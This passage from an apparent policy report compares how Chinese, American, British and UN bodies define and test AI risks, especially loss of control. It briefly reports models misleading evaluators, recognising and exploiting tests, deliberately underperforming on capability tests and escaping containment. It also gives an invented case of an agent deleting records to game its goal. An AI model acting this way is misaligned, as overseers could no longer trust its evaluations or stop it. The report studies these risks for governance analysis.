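| June 2024 | CAICT | Hinton's warning of a takeover is a reason for testing |
| September 2024 | TC260 | The national risk framework lists loss of human control |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA | Scientists should agree on red lines and give early warning of catastrophic AI systems |
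| April 2025 | The Politburo, the party's top leadership | China needs systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |

The dates and some of the people involved are consistent with the hope that these institutes carry safety ideas into government policy. Singer and colleagues thought that the April text "suggests" that CnAISDA's circle may be influencing the leadership. Yet nobody has published evidence that TC260's drafters took the idea of loss of control from CAICT, or that the Politburo took anything from CnAISDA. Both connections are inferences from timing and similar wording. The wording is not very distinctive, since governments also speak of monitoring, warning and emergency response when they plan for floods and epidemics.

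Advice on AI also reached China's leaders by other routes. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI that April. Three months later he warned publicly that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He may have told the Politburo the same, but there is no public record of it. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, also called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The 2021 text predates every AI safety institute, so at least part of the idea was in Chinese policy before there were foreign institutes to learn from.

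The evidence is stronger for committee posts. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a standards group that first met in March 2026, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). At that meeting Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore how countries could recognise each other's test results. Haas's ecologists gained their influence through posts like these. But the other vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency centre, a police research institute and a state information-security testing centre, whose priorities may be quite different.

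Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that by September 2026 TC260 had issued a third version of its framework, and China's AI regulator had publicly raised both loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. These concerns have clearly reached official documents, though it is unclear how.

Attention to catastrophic risks tends to fade as China's AI documents become more binding. An early draft of TC260's technical standard for generative AI mentioned long-term dangers such as deception and biological weapons. The first draft of the national standard based on it, which carries more authority, left them out. Later guidelines for AI emergencies touched on frontier risks only briefly, and a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Testing for catastrophic risks is mostly voluntary. Developers of public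 chatbots must register them with the government and pass tests, including tests for political content, and 302 systems had done so by the end of 2024. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* describes the required tests as concerned with content, discrimination and other domestic matters.

The best evidence that CAICT itself imports foreign ideas comes from its work with companies. In March 2024 it and Concordia AI asked developers for examples of good practice, and their list included a Chinese rendering of "responsible scaling policy", Anthropic's name for its plan to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Nine months later, the safety commitments followed the Seoul text. In both cases readers can compare the Chinese wording with the foreign original. Neither Chinese document is law, and the commitments that Chinese companies signed omit the thresholds central to both originals.

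### Gaining ground at home or influence abroad

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA's creation as a victory for a small group of Chinese experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. In their account, the experts used foreign contacts to gain standing at home. The summits showed Chinese officials that other governments took the dangers seriously, and the experts gained a platform because China needed someone to represent it. Haas's theory allows for experts gaining influence this way, even if officials first turned to them for political reasons.

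Wong and Fedasiuk see a campaign for influence. They argue that Beijing presents itself as a provider of public goods in AI governance, particularly to developing countries, while its own rules treat safety primarily as regime security. If other countries adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, and American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices. Even if Chinese diplomacy is more show than substance, they write, it will improve Beijing's reputation.

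Much of what China did in 2026 fits their argument. At the July conference in Shanghai, it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) described it as evidence of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards. Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) also interpreted the conference as a bid for leadership.

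Some details of CnAISDA's record also support Wong and Fedasiuk. It has an English website but no Chinese one, so it is clearly addressing foreigners. The English version of its founding text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may be catastrophic, while the Chinese version asks for early warning without mentioning thresholds. The revised company commitments of July 2025, as the Chinese security site Secrss published them, describe self-discipline as a "critical foundation for gaining the trust of the international community".

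Diplomacy alone does not explain all of this activity. CAICT was testing AI systems years before there were foreign institutes to impress, and it publishes its results in Chinese. The Shanghai laboratory's tests for scheming and self-replication take effort and could embarrass Chinese developers. Yao and Xue have also repeated their warnings to Chinese audiences, which does not gain China influence abroad.

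The two accounts are mostly about different people. The experts can be sincere even if the officials who support them want China to take part in global discussions, and Singer and colleagues themselves think that was the government's main reason for backing CnAISDA. The main disagreement is over whether the experts can turn that backing into policy that burdens Chinese companies. So far they have had little success. Officials mostly see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor whose views ChinAI summarised, said that China's rules do not require regular adversarial testing of frontier models and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reporting to the government.

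Even a burdensome new rule might be hard to interpret. In 2026, reports suggested that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models. One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether the government feared dangerous models or losing Chinese know-how to foreigners. A requirement to test models for loss of control before release, and to publish the results by name, would be much clearer evidence of concern about dangerous models, because it would slow Chinese companies down without giving China any obvious advantage.

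## American, British and Chinese lists of AI risks compared

Officials in Washington, London and Beijing increasingly name the same AI dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article reprinted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), listed four on which governments were converging: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. The governments' own documents support this only in part. They list many of the same dangers but define them differently, and they seldom state how much danger is too much.

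### Four documents with different purposes

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a companion, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which defines twelve risks for systems that generate text, images or other content and suggests actions against them. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the 2023 framework. NIST says a revision is in progress.

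UK AISI has no comparable catalogue, so readers have to infer its view of risk from what it studies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its first public overview, drew on two years of tests. By then the institute had evaluated more than 30 models and shared most of its results only with officials and companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main subjects as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence. The institute's research agenda adds work on alignment, which means getting models to pursue the aims people intend, and on controlling models that do not.

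In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre. Both bodies answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Alibaba, Huawei, universities and government-linked institutes helped to write the framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it and stress that the framework is not binding. TC260 had issued a third version by September 2026, so this comparison shows the Chinese list as it stood a year earlier.

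The comparison includes the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It is not a government text, but the laboratory is state-backed and its director chairs an official standards group.

| Risk | NIST | UK AISI | TC260 Framework 2.0 | Shanghai framework (not a government text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Named and defined; developers advised to plan tests | Named; tied to tests | Named; no threshold or specific test | Named; threshold and tests |
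| CBRN misuse | Named and defined; developers advised to plan tests and set their own thresholds | Named, mainly for biology and chemistry; tied to tests | Named and described; no threshold or specific test | Named, for biology and chemistry; threshold and tests |
| Loss of control | Not named | Named; tied to tests of autonomous behaviour | Named and described; regular testing advised, no test specified | Named; threshold and tests |
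| Harmful or political content | Violent, hateful and obscene content and disinformation named and defined | Persuasion tested; political content not named | Named; threshold and test in a separate standard | Persuasion and manipulation named; threshold and tests |
| Bias and social harm | Named and defined | Emotional influence studied; bias no longer a listed subject | Named and described; discriminatory answers tested under the separate standard | Not a main subject |
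| Grading of severity | Each organisation sets its own levels | Test scores, no overall grade | Five levels, based on three factors | A warning line and a red line for each danger |

The two government catalogues, from NIST and TC260, agree most on ordinary problems. Both list false statements by chatbots, bias, deepfakes, high energy use, faults that spread from one company's model into another's product, and emotional dependence on AI. They differ on whether to include loss of control, one of the deadliest risks that the GCSP article's title refers to. The closest match on catastrophic risks is between UK AISI and the Shanghai framework, which is not a government position.

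### Which risks have a pass mark

UK AISI publishes measurements of how well AI models perform cyber tasks. The models it tested completed about a tenth of the tasks it rated at apprentice level in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. It does not say what score would make a model too dangerous to release. The American benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is secret, and TC260 lists cyber misuse as a risk without giving a score. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether American, British and Chinese officials would worry about the same model, even though all three can say they take AI hacking seriously.

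NIST's 2024 profile cited research in which language models gave would-be attackers little more help with CBRN weapons than a search engine did. It still advised developers to write a test plan before they build highly capable models, set minimum standards for approving a release, and plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. NIST does not say what risk is unacceptable, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both follow its advice and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

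TC260's advice on weapons is more specific about the remedy and covers measurement in less detail. TC260 advises developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. This may not give lasting protection. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported testing the same approach on open-weight protein models. Removing the data was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains a published model further. This matters a good deal for China because its companies publish the weights of many of their models.

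The Chinese authorities have been most exact about political content. SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from China's market regulator and standards administration, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a TC260 document of February 2024 that set numerical pass marks. Under that document, a company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The questions cover discrimination and privacy as well as politics.

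Researchers at Georgetown University who translated the standard doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly. Even so, a Chinese developer can check whether a chatbot gives too many politically unacceptable answers, but has no official figure for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. This fits Sheehan and Singer's judgement that controlling political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules.

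### How each side grades severity

SESEC, a project that keeps a European standards expert in China, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the framework has five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on what the system is used for, how intelligent it is, and how widely it is used.

The grades are hard to predict because the scheme doesn't assign weights to these factors. TC260 left regulators in each sector to adapt it. For example, a simple chatbot that gives medical advice to 100 million people would rank high for scale and low for intelligence, while a very capable coding model that only 200 engineers can use would rank low for scale and high for intelligence. UK AISI would spend its time on the coding model. A hospital following NIST's guidance would look mainly at the chatbot and decide for itself how often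 it could tolerate wrong advice.

The GCSP article said that TC260's framework has a separate tier for systems trained with about 10²⁶ operations, close to thresholds that South Korean and American lawmakers have used or proposed. This claim is too weakly supported to count as evidence of a shared threshold. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mention such a figure in version 2.0, and computing power is not one of the three grading factors.

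### "Loss of control" worked through

NIST deliberately left loss of control out of its 2024 profile, which covered only risks for which evidence already existed and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. But the profile also advised organisations to make sure they can switch a system off, so an American company could prepare for loss of control without naming it.

TC260 warns that an AI system might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, quotes the passage in Chinese and English. TC260 proposes "circuit breakers", a single control that stops the system, and human authority over final decisions at critical stages. It also wants developers to test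 for the danger regularly. The glossary's English version says they "will be required" to do so, but the Chinese sentence contains no word for "required".

Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the glossary entry, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing and drafted one. Under Li's definition, people lose control of a system if it does not operate according to the objectives they intended, or if they cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition covers far more than the catastrophe described in TC260's passage.

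UK AISI breaks the danger into abilities it can test. One is self-replication, which would require a model to obtain computing power, copy its own weights and run the copy. In simplified settings, models' success rate on such tasks rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, but the institute thought the models would probably still fail in the real world.

The Shanghai framework has a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. When the laboratory tested models in 2025, none crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deceiving people to pursue their own aims.

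Two invented incidents show how much these meanings differ. In the first, testers tell a model to copy itself to another computer on a closed network, and it succeeds in six of ten attempts. UK AISI would record a worrying score, and the Shanghai laboratory would compare that score with its two lines. By Li's definition, nothing has gone wrong, because the model did what people intended and they could have stopped it.

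In the second, a company gives a customer-service agent a badly chosen goal, and it deletes refund records to reduce the number of open complaints. Staff switch it off within a minute. Under Li's definition, this is loss of control because the agent departed from what its owners wanted. It would be of little interest to a British tester looking for models that people cannot stop. If the two governments exchanged yearly totals of "loss-of-control incidents", one total might consist of workplace accidents and the other of warning signs from laboratory tests.

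TC260 also applies *shikong* (loss of control) to the danger that terrorists might learn from an AI model how to build a weapon, which British and American testers would call misuse. Its heading for this danger translates as loss of control over the knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The loss of control here is over dangerous knowledge, and the people who use that knowledge may have full control of the AI model.

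Li also suggested borrowing a definition of control from international law, which has two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Suppose a company trains an AI agent and plans its work, and the agent breaks into a rival's computers without being ordered to. The company had overall control of the agent but not effective control of the break-in. Two governments using different tests could therefore agree that people must keep control of AI but disagree about whether this company had done so.

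### What *anquan* leaves open

English speakers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents and unintended harm) from security (protection from enemies). The Chinese word *anquan* covers both and appears in the ordinary terms for food safety, national security and cybersecurity.

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the Chinese word *anquan*. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) uses "safety" in its title but "safety and security risks" in the text. Liza Mark, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, used "security" for the same Chinese title in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024). In a January 2026 report, CAICT compares AI *anquan* with the older fields of network *anquan* and data *anquan*. In Chinese these are clearly three branches of one subject, but an English translator will probably write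 "AI safety", "cybersecurity" and "data security", which hides the connection.

Neither "safety" nor "security" conveys the framework's full scope. "Safety" suggests faulty machines, which obscures the fact that a cybersecurity committee wrote the framework and that it treats control of information as part of the same task. The framework's advice on bias and on students who rely too heavily on chatbots is easy to miss if the word is translated as "security", which suggests espionage and military matters. An American official who hears a Chinese proposal to cooperate on "AI safety" may expect a discussion of accidents, be surprised when censorship comes up, and mistake a translation problem for deception.

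The word for "controllable", *kekong*, causes a similar difficulty. In the passages the Tsinghua glossary quotes, TC260 wants AI technology to develop in a controllable way, so that it never threatens humanity's survival. It also wants filters to keep a model's output controllable and compliant with the rules. Sheehan and Singer interpret the fear that AI will escape human control as including a fear that it will escape the party's control.

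Chinese experts can still distinguish an accident from an attack by adding a word or two. English is not always precise either, since the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name but continued most of its work. Negotiators can avoid much of the confusion by describing the event they fear, such as a model explaining how to make a nerve agent, instead of just calling it a safety or security risk.

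### Possible sources of the shared wording

Chinese drafters read foreign texts. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes Hong, a Chinese law professor, as saying version 2.0 brought China further into line with international norms. In a December 2024 report, CAICT said it had drawn on international experience and that views of AI risk around the world were converging. It recommended four steps for companies: govern the system as a whole, then identify, assess and respond to risks. NIST's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage.

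The resemblance suggests that CAICT adapted NIST's scheme, but both may derive from ISO 31000, an older international standard for managing risks of every kind, which told organisations to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat them. Any engineer trained in risk management would arrive at a similar list. Chinese researchers also borrow from computer security. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), writing in a Chinese engineering journal, complained that existing schemes for grading the risks of language models were fragmented. They adapted DREAD, a method first developed at Microsoft that scores a threat by its damage, how easily someone can reproduce, exploit or discover it, and how many people it affects.

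Shared science is a second possible source of the similarities. NIST says in its profile that organisations could sort the twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse and wider social harms, and that it derived this grouping partly from the scientific report on AI safety that Britain had commissioned. The experts also meet. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), on priorities for AI safety research, lists Liu Bo of CAICT, two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Elham Tabassi, who helped to write NIST's profile and now works at the Brookings Institution. That document is too recent to have shaped texts written in 2024 and 2025, but it shows a working channel through which later texts could come to resemble each other.

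Company practice probably explains the Shanghai framework best. In 2023 the research organisation METR proposed that developers decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares such policies from twelve companies, including Anthropic, South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42. None of the twelve is from mainland China, but Concordia AI had helped CAICT collect examples of these policies for Chinese developers. The Shanghai framework has the same basic design, with thresholds tied to tests. TC260's framework doesn't, so company practice is a weaker explanation for its wording.

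### How a standards committee agrees

American and Chinese experts have also served together for years on ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that writes AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). America's national standards institute runs its secretariat. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, under a chair who worked for Huawei.

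Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify that a company follows it. Such a standard normally passes through these stages:

1. A member proposes the project. Members are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. Two-thirds of those voting have to approve, and in a large committee at least five have to promise experts.
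2. A working group of these experts writes a draft. They are supposed to contribute as individuals, although many work for companies with an interest in the result.
3. National bodies send written comments, each with a proposed change. The group goes through the comments and records what it did with every one. It may produce several drafts.
4. All national bodies vote on a near-final draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A country that votes no has to give technical reasons, or its vote does not count.
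5. Editors make the remaining corrections. There may be one more vote before publication.

If 24 participating countries vote and nobody else does, 18 votes to 6 is enough to approve a standard, but 17 to 7 is not. Neither the United States nor China can block a standard alone, whereas a single government can hold up a sentence in a climate summary. The committee's leaders still try to avoid outvoting anyone important, because ISO's definition of consensus doesn't require unanimity but does require the absence of "sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned.

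Experts from rival countries could agree on 42001 largely because it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. An organisation that adopts the standard has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose safeguards or explain why it left some out, check the results and make improvements. But a company in Shenzhen might tolerate one leak of private data per 1,000 conversations and a company in Seattle one per million, and both could earn the certificate.

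China adopted 42001 as a national standard in 2024, and NIST has published a table matching its own framework to it. NIST also adapted its definition of an AI system from one of the committee's earlier standards and from the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China.

The committee can therefore help explain why texts from both countries mention risk assessment, impact assessment and continual improvement. It does little to explain their shared interest in biological weapons or runaway AI, because 42001 sets no requirements specific to either.

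Both countries also take part in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Its full members are governments, though companies and research bodies can join its technical work, so proposals there are closer to official policy. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that terms such as "accountability" in one international recommendation on AI ethics can be interpreted differently in different settings, which is a common weakness of wide agreement.

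### What similar wording can prove

Similar wording is good evidence of copying only when the shared words are unusual, as were the phrases from the Seoul commitments that appeared in the Chinese companies' safety pledge of December 2024. A shared sentence like "AI may help terrorists make weapons" would not be good evidence, since anyone who had thought briefly about the subject could write it.

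Americans speak of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. TC260's list omits radiological weapons and adds missiles, as China's older rules on exporting sensitive technology do. The drafters may have taken this concern from abroad and rewritten it in the language of China's arms-control officials, but it is equally possible that those officials raised it themselves.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by an American research group worried about extinction from AI, quotes President Xi Jinping as calling in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". TC260 had called for preventing loss of control ten months earlier, in version 2.0 of its framework. The dates rule out Xi's speech as a source for TC260, but they do not show that TC260 influenced the speech. Xi's speechwriters could have taken the idea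 from TC260, Chinese scientists, foreign news or one another.

The intended audience also matters, since a government may copy foreign wording to please foreigners. Sheehan and Singer looked for signs of this in version 2.0 and found some, including an official English translation. But the regulator released the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though a UN General Assembly meeting was only a week away. Chinese officials were also already turning version 1.0 into standards for domestic industry. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was written mainly for readers in China. Their evidence makes it more likely that the drafters meant what they wrote, wherever the wording came from.

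Drafts that show when a phrase entered a text would be better proof, as would drafters' accounts of where they found it. Matching numerical limits would also help. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. If such a standard set the same limits as a foreign text, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence, and engineers in both countries could run the same test to see whether a model passed.

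## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

Governments have twice asked scientists to write a shared account of AI risks instead of waiting for national lists to converge. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit in 2023, and the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. American and Chinese scientists contribute to both. The Chinese government still nominates an adviser to the Safety Report, but the American government has dropped out and also voted against appointing the UN panel.

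### Who has the last word

The British government commissioned the Safety Report and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The rules, published as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), divide the work among four parties:

- The chair decides what the report covers, appoints the writers and settles the final wording.
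- The writers, mostly academics and researchers at independent institutes, draft the text.
- An advisory panel comments on the drafts. Each government invited to Bletchley may nominate one member, as may the UN, the European Union and the OECD.
- The secretariat, at UK AISI, gathers the panel's comments, coordinates the edits, and advises the chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text useful to officials.

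The report makes no policy recommendations. Its writers may use research that has not gone through peer review. According to Bommasani, they judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it describes its methods and limits.

If panel members dispute a passage, the chair and the secretariat look for wording that everyone accepts. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. The AI Security Institute named the climate panel as the report's inspiration, but one government can hold up a sentence in a climate summary, while in the AI report it can only add a note. Ireland's nominee added one in 2024, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues, who also criticised Britain for setting the rules alone.

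Britain agreed with the other countries to continue running the secretariat only until they found a permanent international home for it (UK government, 2025). The British science ministry, DSIT, said that talks at the UN and in the Network of safety institutes would inform the choice. A year later, UK AISI was still providing the secretariat, now with Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded in Quebec.

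### What the editions found

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024, six months after Bletchley. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. AI then changed too quickly for a yearly report, so the team added two shorter updates. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, covered new capabilities and their risks. The second update, on safeguards, came out before the end of the year (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026.

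| Edition | Misuse | Loss of control | Reliability of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No strong evidence that current models made biological weapons easier to obtain | Current models could not cause it; experts disagreed about future ones | Tests could reveal dangers but not rule them out |
| January 2025 | One developer had raised its rating of its best model's weapons risk from low to medium | Still beyond current models; views on the next several years ranged from implausible to likely | Tests were spot checks that often missed hazards |
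| October 2025 (update) | Several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out help with weapons | In laboratory tests, some models misled their evaluators | Some models could tell that someone was testing them |
| February 2026 | Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks; developers still could not rule out help with biological weapons | Still beyond current models, which were improving at relevant skills | Models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them |

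The finding on biological weapons changed most. In under two years, the International AI Safety Report went from finding no strong evidence of a problem to reporting that developers could not exclude one. This does not show that the danger exists, and the 2026 edition noted that it was still hard to tell how far the need for materials and equipment would hold back an attacker.

On loss of control, the International AI Safety Report gave the range of expert opinion, from "implausible" to "likely", without averaging it. This was honest, but a government could find support for almost any policy within that range. The 2026 edition added forecasts and four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration. Experts can agree on what each scenario would mean even if they disagree about which is likely.

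That edition also concentrated on risks from the most capable models and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had discussed. Bengio and colleagues wanted it to complement the UN panel's broader work.

An annual report can become outdated within months. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025. In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Seven months earlier, the report had found that current systems could not cause loss of control. The incidents do not necessarily contradict that finding, because the report used "loss of control" only for cases with no clear way of regaining control. But an official who had read only the finding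 might have been poorly prepared for them.

### Which governments support the report

The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* covered 30 countries. China's nominee was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The American nominee was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, which also houses NIST. The 2026 edition lists the same nominating countries except the United States, for a total of 29.

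Bengio said the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to endorse the final version. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation. The department may have objected to something in the text, or the administration may have wanted to leave another international project, as it had left the climate panel a month earlier.

China's support is also limited. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. By nominating an adviser, China took part without accepting any particular finding. It could later dispute a sentence on loss of control without contradicting itself, which would be harder if its diplomats had approved the text line by line.

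The American government would not support the 2026 edition, but researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other American universities helped write it. One writer came from Concordia AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers. Leading American developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed a draft. No company from mainland China reviewed it, although the Chinese government supported the report.

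### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Each year, the panel must publish an assessment, based on existing research, of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Like the climate panel, it is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

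The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, after reviews by its telecommunication agency, its digital office and UNESCO (Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). Two are American, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two are Chinese, Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

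The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, so she was mainly objecting to what might follow from its work.

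China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the Russian member's links to state institutions, including a bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

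The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. The report covers seven areas, including AI science, farming, jobs and child safety. The panel wrote that we lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also found that AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the extent of the danger from misuse was poorly understood.

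The United Nations panel reported that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. It considered most governments, even in rich countries, short of the technical staff they need, and suggested that national and regional AI safety institutes could help.

The report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom had to endorse every point. It sometimes presents conflicting studies side by side. For example, one study found that employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while another found almost no effect in Denmark. The report also lists subjects on which the members could not reach confident conclusions.

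The General Assembly barred the panel from considering military uses of AI, so the panel left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The restriction may have made the panel easier for governments to accept, but it excludes some of what the American and Chinese governments fear most from each other.

### Two reports with shared authors

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Several other members of the UN panel have worked on the Safety Report. Hoda Heidari helped write the January 2025 edition, Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Several people from Mila, which helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, also contributed to the UN report.

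The UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for its central theme, the "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may choose the wrong policy and those who wait for proof may act too late. Because the panel draws on the Safety Report, readers should not count agreement between the two reports on AI risk as independent confirmation.

The overlap helped the UN panel publish quickly, because its members did not have to start from nothing. Governments that had no part in the Safety Report also received some of its findings through a body they had helped to appoint. But the overlap makes both reports depend heavily on Bengio's reputation. At the Security Council, he called for immediate action against the threat from uncontrolled AI. An American or Chinese official who dislikes that aim now has a reason to distrust two reports presented as neutral, even though scientists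 are entitled to such views and Haas expected members of an epistemic community to have a policy aim.

### Following one finding

The finding that models can recognise tests shows how far evidence travels through these reports. In 2025 Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given a random example of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

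In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report warned that models were recognising tests more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In July the UN panel cited Needham and colleagues on the same problem. It added that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on human instructions or without being told to. The panel's report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva that month.

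The evidence is much weaker after that. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, summarises the Safety Report for the public. Officials may learn about a finding from a summary, but the summary does not show that anyone used the finding in a decision. The British technology secretary, Kyle (2025), sent an earlier edition directly to the chair of parliament's science committee, but his letter shows only that the report was delivered.

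The interim edition had a clearer influence on NIST's 2024 profile, whose drafters took their grouping of risks partly from it, but not any finding about how serious those risks were. Influence on decisions would be hard to prove even with better records, because governments with their own testers can learn the same facts without reading either report. British officials also see the Safety Report's evidence early, since UK AISI runs the secretariat.

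### Independence without government ownership

In the Carnegie study, Pouget and colleagues advised against a purely scientific process at the UN. They feared it would dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments.

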